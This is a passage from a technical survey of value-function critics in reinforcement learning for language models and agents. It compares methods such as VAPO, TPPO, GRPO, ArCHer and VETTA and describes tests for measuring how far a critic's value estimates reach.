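The policy did better when its advantages used some bootstrapping, even though the critic's targets used none. Yuan and colleagues suggest that noisy targets do less harm when fitting a critic by squared error than when updating a policy. The score also depended on how long the critic was pretrained. After 100 steps of the main training, it was 20.6% with 50 pretraining steps, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues attribute the decline at 150 to overfitting.

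The VC-PPO ablations are weaker evidence about reward decay than they appear. VC-PPO without separate values of λ scored 29.4%, the same as with λ = 1 for both critic and policy, and two of the three other benchmark scores also match, so both runs probably used the same setting. If so, the drop from 41.9% shows the effect of noise in the policy's advantages, and the comparison doesn't test a critic with λ = 0.95.

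### A λ that depends on the length of the response

A follow-up from the same company, ByteDance, provides a better test. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept critic pretraining and λ = 1 for the critic, and made the policy's λ depend on the length l of the response:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 l)

The average jump is then 5% of the response's length. A 400-token response gets the usual 0.95, and an 8,000-token response gets 0.9975, which makes its average jump 400 tokens.

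The rule makes the share of the reward that reaches a token directly depend on the token's relative position in the response instead of the number of tokens. For any long response, this share falls to 37% at 5% of the response's length from the end, 0.005% at the halfway point and two billionths at the start. Early tokens therefore still depend almost entirely on changes in the critic's estimates for their credit.

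The full method in *VAPO* scored 60 on AIME 2024, and ordinary PPO scored 5. Removing only critic pretraining lowered the full method's score to 11, removing only the separate values of λ lowered it to 33, and fixing only the policy's λ lowered it to 45. Removing any one of the other four changes, which concern the policy update and the sampling, lowered it by 5 to 14 points. *VAPO* attributes the drop to 33 to exponential decay of the reward, which implies that the critic in that run did bootstrap.

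The length of the run makes that explanation plausible. Training took 5,000 gradient steps, with 8,192 responses in each batch. If each mini-batch held 512 responses, the run covered about 310 batches. At λ = 0.95, a table could have carried value back at most about 6,200 tokens by the end, and much less for most of the run. But poor pretraining did more harm than decay, so slow propagation wasn't the critic's largest problem.

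### Critics that recognise mistakes too late

Monte Carlo targets remove the propagation delay, but they don't ensure that a critic can identify which steps helped. In *SPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a critic with γ = λ = 1 on responses of up to 8,192 tokens and plotted its estimates along correct and incorrect responses to the same problems. In one featured example and ten randomly chosen problems, the curves for correct and incorrect responses overlapped until close to the end. The researchers call this the tail effect and argue that the critic learns to recognise cues near the final answer instead of evaluating the reasoning.

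With λ = 1, each token's advantage is R − V(s_t), the reward minus the critic's value estimate. If the estimate hardly changes until the last few tokens, all the earlier tokens receive nearly the same credit. In a correct response, the estimate then rises towards 1 and the advantage of the last tokens falls towards 0, so credit depends on a token's position rather than on what it contributed.

The plots alone can't show how much of this delay is an error. If a response goes wrong only in its last lines, even a perfect critic would separate it from a correct response late. Determining how much is error requires measuring the true values independently.

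*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a critic's estimates with measured values at several points within each response. The researchers saved an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model at steps 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 of PPO training with γ = λ = 1. Each saved version answered the same 64 training problems eight times. The researchers cut every response at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and had the model finish the text 128 times from each cut. The share of correct finishes estimates the true value at that point. They then checked whether the critic's estimate moved in the same direction as the measured value between neighbouring cuts, leaving out pairs where the measured value did not change.

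The directions agreed 50.34% of the time at step 100 and 45.91% at step 500, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In one response, the model correctly wrote that sin²x = 0 but then wrongly claimed that x = 0 was the only solution. The measured chance of success dropped by 0.992 across that claim, while the critic's estimate rose by 0.036.

Measurement noise explains little of this. With 128 finishes per cut, the standard error of a measured change can reach 0.06, so some measured directions are wrong by chance. But in a separate test with a fixed policy, counting only changes larger than one standard error raised an ordinary critic's score only from 50.5% to 51.2%. That test also shows that a changing policy isn't the main reason for the near-random directions, although policy changes may have contributed to the later decline.

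The two findings are consistent, because the cuts stop at 90% of each response and so leave out most of the tail, where the *SPPO* plots show critics finally separating right answers from wrong ones. Before the tail, the critic's values may roughly reflect how hard a problem is, but they barely indicate which steps improve the chance of solving it.

The form of the training signal probably makes these changes hard to learn. Suppose one step raises the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.55. The targets for the passages before and after the step are all 0 or 1, with a variance of about 0.25. A critic that assigns 0.525 to both passages adds only 0.0006 to its average squared error, so learning to distinguish them barely reduces the error. The difference would equal one standard error only with about 200 independent outcomes from each passage. A response of thousands of tokens supplies thousands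 of targets, but they all depend on the same outcome.

#### One value for the whole response

*SPPO* treats the complete response as a single action and trains the critic to predict the probability of a correct answer from the prompt alone. Because there is only one step, value does not need to propagate backward across tokens, and every token receives the same advantage, R − V(prompt).

Across five mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 58.1% with this method, 57.4% with GRPO and 56.4% with PPO. Using a 1.5-billion-parameter critic raised the method's average to 58.6%. These differences are small, but the method needs only one response per prompt, and *SPPO* reports matching GRPO's best performance 5.9 times as fast. The method also matched or beat PPO on five simulated control tasks with a single success-or-failure reward at the end, so the difficulty isn't limited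 to text.

The method does not distinguish good steps from bad ones within a response. Its critic has the simpler task of predicting the model's success rate on each prompt, but its predictions are still imprecise. On 200 new prompts, they had a correlation of 0.64 with the measured success rate, and the critic typically predicted about 0.5 for problems the model almost never solved.

#### Adding up evidence token by token

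Tracking-Value PPO, the method in *TPPO*, keeps a value for each partial response but builds it differently. For a fixed policy and a reward of 0 or 1, Bayes' rule gives the effect of each new token on the odds of success:

new odds = old odds × P(token | eventual success) / P(token | eventual failure)

If the probability of success is 0.5, the odds are 1 to 1. A token three times as common in successful continuations as in failed ones raises the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. Changes in log-odds add up, so the critic outputs one at each token and converts the running total to a probability to estimate the value. Training fits all the running totals to the final outcome at once, so the model learns each change from every later position without bootstrapping.

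In the fixed-policy test, with the same loss function for both critics, this raised agreement on direction from 50.7% to 52.7%. During full training, it beat PPO's critic by 3.9 to 6.8 percentage points from step 200 onward, but its agreement at step 500 was still close to guessing, between roughly 50% and 53%. The advantages also had the correct sign 15 to 20 percentage points more often, though this test is easier for a critic whose estimates always lie between 0 and 1, because the final outcome then determines the sign.

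The effect on the model's accuracy was much larger. The table shows average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks, counting each year of AIME separately, after training with eight responses per prompt.

| Method | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 34.6% | 37.5% |
| GRPO | 35.4% | 38.5% |
| VAPO | 32.0% | 37.6% |
| SPPO | 35.6% | 38.0% |
| Tracking-Value PPO | 41.6% | 45.9% |

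The new critic identified more accurately which way the value moves, but this improvement seems too small to explain the whole gain. Its value estimates also had lower error, and the training curves suggest steadier policy updates. An ordinary critic also improved when it predicted the probability of success with a classification loss instead of squared error, though by less than the full method. *Start Classifying* (2026) likewise proposes that critics for language models learn values by classification.

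VAPO's lead over other methods didn't carry over to these smaller models, and SPPO and GRPO performed almost equally well. The ranking of methods evidently depends on the model and the training recipe. Tracking-Value PPO hasn't been tested on models with more than 9 billion parameters, and its formula requires a reward of 0 or 1 and γ = 1.

### Critics that reason before giving a value

An ordinary critic reads a partial response and outputs a number in one pass through the network. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a larger network would make that number more accurate. They held the policy fixed and trained critics from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on Monte Carlo returns, using ten random seeds for each size. The average error was about the same at every size, though individual seeds varied considerably.

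They suggest a theoretical reason. For some decision problems, computing the value is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. A network of fixed depth probably can't solve all such problems in one pass, but it can if it first writes out enough intermediate steps. This is a worst-case argument, so it doesn't establish that judging a half-finished mathematics solution is that hard.

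The generative critic writes out its reasoning and then gives a score from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the size and recent average reward of the model it is judging, since the same partial solution may be promising for a strong model and hopeless for a weak one. The critic first learns to imitate sample assessments from GPT-5, then trains with reinforcement learning, where it receives a reward of 1 − (r − v)² for predicting v when the outcome is r. Reinforcement learning reduced its mean squared error from 0.137 after imitation to 0.051, compared with 0.129 for GPT-5.

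Accuracy increased with model size for generative critics but not for ordinary ones. Generative critics were also better at choosing the most promising of several continuations of the same text. With two candidates, the ordinary critic chose correctly 60% of the time and the generative critic 71%. With eight, they chose correctly 20% and 33% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. These scores aren't comparable with those from the direction test above, which follows a single response instead of ranking alternatives.

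After full training, the model averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.4% for VC-PPO and 50.2% for GRPO. Shan and colleagues found that the lead grew during training. But the method needs about 2.1 times as much computation per iteration as PPO, and it assigns values to segments of text instead of individual tokens. Like VC-PPO, it trains the critic with λ = 1, so the improvement comes from better evaluation of each passage rather than faster propagation.

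### Training without a critic

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) became popular largely because it avoids all these difficulties. It samples several complete responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards. Each token in response i receives the advantage

Â_i = (R_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

In GRPO, if two of eight responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every token in a correct response gets an advantage of +1.73, and every token in an incorrect one gets −0.58. The first token receives the same credit as the last from the first update onward, however long the response is. GRPO has no learned value function, so there is no backward propagation of value to measure and no bootstrapping error.

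GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit. Correct reasoning therefore loses credit if an arithmetic slip spoils the answer, and a useless detour gains credit if the answer is right. *OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the tokens that matter receive a smaller share of the credit as responses get longer. If 20 tokens in a response of 8,000 determine the outcome, they receive 0.25% of the total credit. GRPO also has to generate several full responses per prompt, and a group provides no training signal if all its responses are right or all are wrong.

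Some methods try to recover token-level credit without a critic. *OPPO* also adds up log-odds, but it gets them from the language model by comparing each token's probability with and without the correct answer in the prompt. The running total estimates the chance of success at every token and requires only one extra pass through the model. However, the method needs a reference answer and uses the model's ordinary predictions in place of its predictions for failed responses. This approximation is worst when success and failure are about equally likely, which is when credit matters most. *VIMPO* (2026) instead derives values from the policy. It takes the starting value from the average reward of a group of responses, sets the value after the response ends to zero, and requires the values in between to satisfy a Bellman-type consistency condition.

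### Bootstrapping over thousands of tokens at a time

Recent work has returned to step-by-step propagation, but with much longer steps. Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust the Critic More* that existing methods for problems with checkable answers all use λ near 1 for the policy, and that GRPO is the λ = 1 method with a group average in place of a critic. The model must therefore finish each response before it can learn from it. Their method, AC2, uses λ = 0 and treats chunks of up to 10,000 tokens as actions. It takes the beginning of an old response, has the model write several alternative next chunks, and scores each by the critic's estimate at the end of that chunk.

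The critic also learns from these estimates. Its target for the text before the chunks is the average of its scores after them, so each refit moves value back one chunk. A response of 50,000 tokens needs about five refits, compared with about 2,500 for token-level training at λ = 0.95. Designers of agents that act over many turns can similarly shorten the distance by treating each turn as one step.

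For each problem, AC2 first trains its critic on the real outcomes of completed responses instead of relying on bootstrapping to bring in the reward. This continues until the critic's error falls below a threshold and the model has found at least one correct solution. The method then switches to chunks, but the model still completes its responses on about a quarter of the problems that have switched. The critic is the language model itself, prompted to estimate the chance of success. When an earlier attempt has succeeded, the prompt includes that solution for comparison, which makes the critic more accurate.

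Wen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write proofs for olympiad problems. GRPO's best score was 18.5%. AC2 passed that score with 2.5 times less computation for generating text and later reached 20.6%. The reduction came partly from needing fewer training steps and partly from not having to finish every response.

Training stalled earlier when the researchers removed the accuracy threshold, and also when they cut the chunks to 2,000 tokens. With the shorter chunks, value crosses a 50,000-token response in 25 jumps instead of five, and each jump adds a new error, so accumulated error may explain the earlier plateau. But shorter chunks also give the critic less text to tell two continuations apart, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

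## Critics for multi-turn language-model agents

At each turn, a language-model agent writes a response, such as a search query or a terminal command. The environment carries it out, and the result becomes part of the text the model reads next. A designer training a critic for such an agent can count each token or each turn as one step. Counting turns shortens the path from the final reward to the first decision, as AC2's long chunks do, and often by much more.

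### Tokens or turns

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, trained agents to complete tasks in a computer terminal, with a limit of 64 turns and 65,536 tokens per episode. An episode that reached both limits would average 1,024 tokens per turn. The table shows how many times the critic must be refitted before its estimate at the start of the episode reaches half the true value. As before, it assumes γ = 1, initial estimates of zero, exact fits and no generalisation.

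| One step is | One-step targets | λ = 0.95 | Monte Carlo targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A token | 65,536 | about 3,280 | 1 |
| A turn | 64 | 4 | 1 |

Real episodes are shorter. The agents averaged only 26 to 30 turns, and a critic can skip the terminal output, which the agent doesn't choose. Carrying value back through a typical episode would therefore take about 30 one-step backups, each from one turn to the previous one.

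Errors also accumulate over 64 backups instead of 65,536. Total error probably falls by a smaller factor than the number of backups, because a critic that evaluates a whole response at once may make a larger error at each backup.

The appropriate discount factor also depends on whether a step is a turn or a token. A γ of 0.95 per turn gives an effective horizon of 20 turns, or about 20,000 tokens in this example, whereas the same γ per token gives a horizon of 20 tokens. To apply the same discount over a 1,024-token turn, a token-level critic would need a γ of about 0.99995.

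### ArCHer: one-step backups between turns

*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) combines a turn-level critic with a policy that chooses one token at a time. CHAI, an earlier turn-level method, keeps its policy frozen and uses the critic only to pick the best of several candidate responses.

ArCHer's critic has two parts. Q(s,a) estimates the value of giving response a after conversation s, and V(s) estimates the value of the conversation before the agent responds. Training minimises two squared errors:

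E[ (Q(s,a) − r − γV⁻(s′))² ]

E[ (V(s) − Q⁻(s,a))² ]

V⁻ and Q⁻ are slowly averaged target networks. The first loss uses stored turns from all earlier policies. The second uses new responses that the current policy generates for stored conversations, so V tracks the current policy and needs no maximum over all possible responses. The difference Q − V serves as the reward for every token in a response.

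In ArCHer, a reward takes two fits to move back one turn, first from Q to V and then from V to the previous turn's Q, and each fit uses a delayed copy of the other network. The listed averaging weight of 0.9 most likely means that each update keeps 90% of the old copy, so each copy lags by about ten updates. Value would then move back one turn every 20 updates at best, and cross a 20-turn game in just under 400. ArCHer makes 50 critic updates per round of data collection, and on the 20-question games it trains the critic for 10 or 20 rounds before changing the policy. Those 500 to 1,000 updates are enough to cover the whole game if the networks fit their targets quickly.

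Zhou and colleagues tested ArCHer on text games and a simulated shop. In Twenty Questions, the agent has to identify a hidden word from a set of 157 and loses a point for each question that doesn't name it. A variant uses ten words, and another game has 100 cities. The Detective Game takes 51 steps to solve, and the shopping task allows ten steps. The discount factors, from 0.9 to 0.98, give effective horizons of 10 to 50 turns, close to the length of each task.

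ArCHer matched the best earlier method on the Detective Game and beat all of them on the other tasks. In Twenty Questions it reached an average score of −17 with fewer than 1,000 samples, while token-level PPO needed more than 100,000. This hundredfold difference reflects more than ArCHer's longer steps, because ArCHer also reuses old data, whereas PPO discards it and needed at least 1,024 new games for each stable update. PPO's discount, listed as 0.95, may also contribute. If the program applied it at every token, PPO's effective horizon covered only two or three questions.

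In a better test of propagation, Zhou and colleagues replaced the one-step targets with Monte Carlo returns, using only data from the three latest policies. The Monte Carlo critic sometimes learned faster at first, which they attribute to faster propagation, but it didn't improve reliably over the whole run. A recorded return reflects the policy that produced it, so it goes out of date as the policy changes. A one-step target uses the recorded outcome of only one turn and current estimates for the rest.

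Zhou and colleagues also derived error bounds for both kinds of critic. The worst-case bound for a token-level critic is larger by a factor of about γ√L, where L is the number of tokens per turn. At γ = 0.95, this factor is about 8 for 64-token turns and 30 for 1,024-token turns. The bounds are upper limits, so the actual errors may differ by less.

### Digi-Q: controlling a phone from recorded attempts

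*Digi-Q* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same two losses to train an agent that operates an Android phone. The agent sees the screen and issues commands such as a tap at given coordinates. Episodes last at most 10 steps for general tasks and 20 for web shopping. After each step, another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, judges whether the agent has completed the task and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Training uses only recorded attempts, about 1,000 to 1,300 for each set of tasks.

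The critic builds on a vision-language model, which processes images and text. The researchers first trained this model to predict whether an action would visibly change the screen. They then froze it and trained small value networks on its internal features, using one-step targets from delayed copies of those networks. To improve the policy, they sampled 16 actions at each recorded screen and trained the agent to imitate the one with the highest estimated value, if that value was above average.

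| Agent | General tasks | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 22.9% | 25.0% |
| Imitating successful attempts | 54.5% | 43.8% |
| DigiRL, recorded data only | 59.0% | 47.6% |
| Digi-Q, recorded data only | 71.2% | 58.0% |
| DigiRL, with new attempts | 74.5% | 57.3% |

DigiRL, an earlier method, trains its critic on Monte Carlo returns, but it also differs from Digi-Q in other ways. Bai and colleagues also tested Digi-Q with only the critic's targets changed to Monte Carlo returns, and its success rate on web shopping fell from 58.0% to 37.5%. They attribute the fall to noise in the returns. One-step backups can also combine information from different recordings. In one example, the agent learned a short successful route from recordings of a long success and a short failure.

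Other design choices affected success as much as the targets did. The success rate was 31.9% when the researchers skipped the training on screen changes, and 37.5% when they kept the critic but trained the policy with an ordinary policy gradient.

More backups didn't necessarily help. The selected settings amount to 800 value updates, 20 in each of 40 iterations, although the researchers tried up to three times as many iterations. When they trained a whole 3-billion-parameter model with one-step targets, its judgements of individual actions became less accurate after a certain point, which too few backups wouldn't explain. Freezing the large model also greatly reduced the computation needed for each update. The longest run with frozen features processed about 30 times as many samples as the longest run without frozen features, using roughly a third less computation.

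### Combining turn-level and token-level critics

A turn-level critic gives every token in a response the same credit. Several 2026 methods add a token-level critic to distinguish between them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, trained one network with two outputs, a value before each response and a value before each token. VETTA gives token j of response k the advantage

A(k,j) = A_turn(k) + w[ A_token(k,j) − average of A_token over response k ]

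The turn-level critic therefore sets the average credit for the response, and the token-level critic only redistributes credit within it. The weight w controls how much credit is redistributed.

Neither critic uses pure one-step targets. The turn-level critic uses GAE-based targets with γ = λ = 0.95. In a 50-turn episode, the final reward reaches half its true effect on the first turn's value estimate after three exact refits. Discounting limits the reward's influence much more, leaving it only 8% of its weight at that turn. The token-level critic uses γ = λ = 1, so its targets are Monte Carlo returns.

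If the reward comes at the end of a response, every token in that response has the same return, and subtracting the average in the token-level correction removes that return. This leaves only the difference between the critic's average value over the response and its value just before the token. The quality of the correction therefore depends on the critic's ability to tell one part of a response from another, which the token-level critics in mathematics training largely lacked.

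VETTA had the highest overall success rate on all four benchmarks. The table compares it with Turn-PPO, which uses only turn-level values, and with a version of PPO that passes token-level credit across turns.

| Task | Turn limit | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO | VETTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban puzzles, reward only at the end | 15 | 35.4% | 78.1% | 84.9% |
| Sokoban puzzles, frequent rewards | 15 | 29.2% | 78.7% | 80.7% |
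| ScienceWorld experiments | 50 | 40.6% | 50.7% | 52.2% |

Most of the improvement over token-level PPO on these tasks came from treating each turn as one step. The further gain from combining the critics is less certain. The Sokoban figures average three evaluations of one trained model, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs. Performance also depended heavily on w. Raising w from 1 to 3 increased a 1.5-billion-parameter agent's success rate from 59.7% to 73.8% on a simulated shopping task, but reduced it from 91.9% to 79.8% on household tasks.

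Chen and colleagues kept only the first two of the original model's 28 layers in the critic, which cut the critic's computing time by about 87% on the household tasks and 91% on the shopping task. The smaller critic also produced higher success rates on both.

### When a critic is worth its cost

Developers of open-source models largely stopped using critics after DeepSeek-R1 performed well with GRPO. Wei and colleagues ran more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, to find out when a critic helps. They gave PPO and GRPO the same policy objective and varied the batch size, the number of episodes per update.

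They also varied how much PPO's advantages depended on the critic. As in VAPO, λ increased with episode length, with an average jump of 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5 times that length. The shortest jump relies most on the critic's intermediate estimates. The critic was always trained on Monte Carlo returns, which gave it the final reward directly, so the experiments compare ways of using such a critic and provide no evidence about how fast one-step backups carry value.

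The table shows the batch size from which GRPO either outperformed PPO or tied with it. Pendulum and HalfCheetah are simulated control tasks, and HalfCheetah involves a running robot.

| Task | Jump 0.1 | Jump 0.5 | Jump 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 steps | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 steps | GRPO leads from 256 | GRPO leads from 1,024 | GRPO leads from 1,024 |
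| Pendulum, 200 steps | GRPO leads at 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 steps | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 steps | GRPO leads from 4,096 | Tie at 16,384 | PPO leads at 16,384 |
| HalfCheetah, 200 steps | Tie from 256 | PPO leads at 65,536 | PPO leads at 65,536 |
| Mathematics | GRPO leads from 1,024 | Tie from 1,024 | Tie from 256 |
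| Terminal agents | Not tested | Tie at 2,048 | Tie at 2,048 |

Longer episodes generally delayed the point at which GRPO caught up. Because GRPO credits every action equally, a longer episode adds more irrelevant variation to each update. Wei and colleagues summarise this with an approximation for how closely an update from B episodes points in the best direction:

expected cosine ≈ c/√(1 + ν/B)

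Here c is how closely the update would agree with the best direction given an unlimited batch, and ν measures the noise. A critic can reduce ν, but its errors can also reduce c. Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 500, and GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 4,000. PPO's updates then point closer to the best direction than GRPO's until the batch size exceeds about 5,700. In the control tasks, lengthening episodes from 5 to 200 steps raised GRPO's measured noise from 13 to 533 in Pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah.

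For the terminal agents, the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and averaged its scores on two benchmarks. The untrained model scored 18.0%.

| Batch size | GRPO | PPO, jump 0.5 | PPO, jump 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1% | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| 512 | 32.9% | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| 2,048 | 38.9% | 39.1% | 38.5% |

Critics helped most when compute was scarce. PPO with a batch of 128 matched GRPO with a batch of 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. The PPO figure excludes about 50 GPU-hours of critic pretraining shared across all the PPO runs, but adding all of it to this one run would still leave PPO using less than half of GRPO's compute. At a batch of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less compute. Each terminal result comes from one training run, and the critics had access to the grading tests, which the agents did not.

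In the control tasks, the critic helped mainly as a baseline, the expected result that PPO subtracts from the actual one. Setting λ to 1, which removes all bootstrapping from the advantages, changed scores by at most 0.004 on a scale of 0 to 1, compared with a jump of 1.5.

### Methods that still depend on one-step propagation

ArCHer and Digi-Q depend fully on the speed of backward value propagation, because their critics learn about later turns only through the next turn's estimate. AC2 depends on it only between long chunks. VETTA's turn-level critic bootstraps over longer distances and needs only a few refits. VC-PPO, VAPO and the PPO agents in Wei and colleagues' study don't depend on it, because their critics use Monte Carlo targets. GRPO doesn't depend on it either.

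In ArCHer and Digi-Q, values also have to propagate back through only a few turns. Episodes last at most 60 turns and the critics receive hundreds or thousands of updates, so the discount factor and estimation errors are more likely than propagation speed to limit how far ahead the critics can predict rewards. One-step propagation would become slow again for an agent that acted over thousands of turns, unless its designers grouped turns into longer steps or used targets that span many turns.

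## Measuring how far ahead a trained value function sees

The reach calculated from a run's settings is only a prediction, and a neural network's actual reach can be much longer or shorter than the estimate for a table. Anyone who has the trained value function and can run episodes can measure its reach directly.

### Comparing estimates with rollouts

A rollout measures the reward that comes after a chosen state by running an episode from that state under a fixed policy. The test compares the average reward over many rollouts with the value function's estimate, using states at increasing distances before a reward.

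1. Freeze the value function and the policy, including any randomness in the policy's choices. For Q-learning, use the greedy policy.
2. Choose one reward or penalty. Run episodes, and from those that reach it, save the states 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on steps before it.
3. Run new episodes from each saved state and record only the discounted contribution of the chosen reward. The average is the reward's true effect at that state.
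4. Train a control copy of the value function on the same transitions, with the chosen reward set to zero. The estimated effect is the original estimate minus the control's.
5. At each distance, divide the average estimated effect by the average true effect, and plot this share. The reach is the last distance before it drops below one half.

The corridor needs no control, because the exit gives the only reward and all estimates started at zero.

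Step 3 needs new episodes because every saved state comes from an episode that reached the reward, and counting those episodes would overstate how often the reward follows these states. With Q-learning, an estimate can exceed the rollout average without being wrong, because it is an estimate of the return under the best possible actions, and the greedy policy may make mistakes later.

Averages can also hide a value function's failure to distinguish between states. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, froze a 1.5-billion-parameter language model and collected about 5,000 partial solutions to about 1,000 mathematics problems. They estimated the true value of each partial solution from 20 continuations. On problems it hadn't trained on, a PPO critic with λ = 1 had an average error of 0.161. Using the average reward of 40 complete responses to the same problem, regardless of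 the partial solution, gave an error of 0.164. The critic's estimates were nearly identical to those averages. Such a critic would pass the test far from the reward, where a partial solution's chance of success is still close to the problem's overall success rate. The near-chance results that Wang and colleagues found for the direction of value changes suggest the same weakness.

To detect this, a tester can use half of the rollouts to sort the states at each distance into a high-value and a low-value group, then use the other half to measure the true gap between the groups. The gap in the value function's estimates should match this measured gap. Using separate halves prevents lucky rollouts from exaggerating the measured gap.

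### The number of rollouts

Suppose the chosen reward has a fixed size and follows a state with probability p, after a fixed number of steps. With N rollouts, the standard error of its measured effect, as a fraction of the effect, is

√((1−p)/(pN))

The discount cancels out of the relative error because it shrinks the effect and the noise equally. At p = 0.5, a relative standard error of 10% requires 100 rollouts per distance, or 1,000 for ten distances. The tester can spread the 100 rollouts at each distance over 20 states. Measuring each state to the same precision would require 20,000 rollouts in total.

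Rare events need many more rollouts. A disaster that follows only 1% of the time needs 9,900 per distance. Recording the whole return instead of only the chosen reward's contribution also increases the number needed. If other rewards give the return a standard deviation of 10, measuring a reward of 1 that is 100 steps away, at γ = 0.99 and p = 0.5, takes about 300,000 rollouts instead of 100.

With 20 continuations, even a perfect critic would show an average error of about 0.09 on states whose true value is 0.5, so part of the error that Chen and colleagues measured is sampling noise. *VinePPO* (2024) used 256 rollouts at each reasoning step and counted an estimate as correct if it fell within 0.05 of their average. A perfect critic would meet this standard about 88% of the time at a true value of 0.5, and more often near 0 or 1. The PPO critic's accuracy reached only 65%, so noise can't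 explain most of its failures.

### Changing a distant reward

Another test measures how quickly the value function responds to a change in reward. The tester makes two copies of the trained network, along with its target network and optimiser settings, and adds a fixed amount to the chosen reward in one copy's training data. Both copies then train on the same transitions in the same order, with the policy fixed. The gap between their estimates at an early state should eventually equal the added amount times the discounted chance of reaching the reward. The tester counts the updates until the gap reaches half that value. For Q-learning, the added amount should be too small to change which actions are best.

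In a table, this gap grows according to the same coin formula as the original learning, regardless of the estimates when the reward changed. At α = 0.1, the gap at cell 99 takes 997 episodes to reach half its final size. If the original run lasted only 500 episodes, a good estimate at cell 99 must have come from something other than step-by-step backward propagation.

A network may respond more slowly late in training than it did at first. Rawat reviews evidence that networks gradually lose the ability to fit new targets. Many runs also reduce the step size over time. The tester should therefore restore the original step size and check a state next to the reward. If that state also responds slowly, distance from the reward isn't the cause.

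van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, used a stricter version to identify agents that plan with a learned model. Their grid has two exits at opposite ends, worth 4 and 2. After the agent has learned this, the researchers reduce the 4 to 1 and train the agent only in a small area around that exit, which it can't leave without ending the episode. They then let it train everywhere and test how soon it heads for the other exit from the middle of the grid. The score is the number of training steps in this last phase, weighted by the share of test episodes in which the agent still fails to reach the better exit in time.

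| Method | Score | Score with a tenth of the step size |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 39,520 | Not reported |
| Sarsa with eligibility traces, λ = 0.95 | 14,920 | 134,820 |
| Learned model, one backup of the current state per step | 1,720 | 1,870 |
| Learned model, value iteration at every step | 0 | 0 |

Sarsa is like Q-learning but bootstraps from the action the agent takes next. Reducing Sarsa's step size tenfold raised its score ninefold, close to the prediction from the corridor count. Value iteration scored zero because it updated the whole grid before the agent left the area around the changed exit.

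In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) argued that this score also depends on exploration, how the agent represents states, and where the test episodes start. They replaced it with a pass-or-fail test. An agent passes if it performs nearly optimally while it still sees only the changed area. They then train the agent everywhere as a control, because an agent that fails there too may be unable to learn the new task.

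In their tabular experiment, three model-based methods learned the original task about equally well, but only one passed, which backed up randomly chosen states using a model that predicted one step ahead. A second method backed up only the current state and failed because the values outside the small area received no updates. The third also backed up randomly chosen states, but its model predicted two steps ahead and assumed that the agent still followed its old policy outside the small area. Reward earned is a poor substitute for inspecting the values, because Sarsa earned more than the two methods that failed even though it had not adapted either. It kept walking to the exit now worth 1, while they wandered back and forth.

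A replay memory can also delay the response, because it still contains the old reward. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) distinguishes updating what the agent knows about the changed reward from carrying that information to other states. Changing the reward in both the environment and the stored transitions removes the delay caused by the old reward in memory.

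### Why a small TD error does not show convergence

Reading the average TD error from a training log takes less work than either test, but it can't replace them. In a corridor of L cells with γ = 1 and a reward of 1 at the exit, the true value is 1 everywhere. Suppose the estimate is 1 − 1/L at cell 0, next to the exit, and falls by 1/L with each further cell, reaching 0 at the start. Every cell's target is then 1/L above its estimate. With 1,000 cells, every TD error is 0.001, yet the value error at the start is 1, the same as with no training.

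In an untrained corridor, a single large TD error beside the exit would at least reveal the problem. Here even the largest TD error is tiny. The value error is large because it accumulates. With both errors measured as shortfalls,

value error at cell k = TD error at cell k + γ × value error at cell k−1

The general version of this identity is in Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*. They also derived bounds for the states a policy visits. If the average size of the TD error is 1 and γ = 0.99, the average value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. (When outcomes are random, the bounds apply to each state-action pair's average TD error, called its Bellman error.)

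Their experiments evaluated a fixed, fully trained policy for each of five simulated robots. Because the simulator and the policy were both deterministic, a single 1,000-step rollout from each tested state-action pair gave almost exactly the true value. They compared three training methods. The first minimised the TD error directly, adjusting the estimates on both sides of the equation. The second used ordinary one-step targets from a slowly averaged target network, and the third used Monte Carlo targets.

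One experiment used a single training episode that contained every transition the policy would make, so missing data couldn't explain the errors. The table gives average absolute errors for two of the robots.

| Training method | HalfCheetah, TD error | HalfCheetah, value error | Walker2d, TD error | Walker2d, value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise TD error directly | 0.41 | 23.39 | 0.16 | 8.87 |
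| One-step targets | 0.76 | 8.89 | 0.16 | 1.92 |
| Monte Carlo targets | 2.76 | 2.75 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

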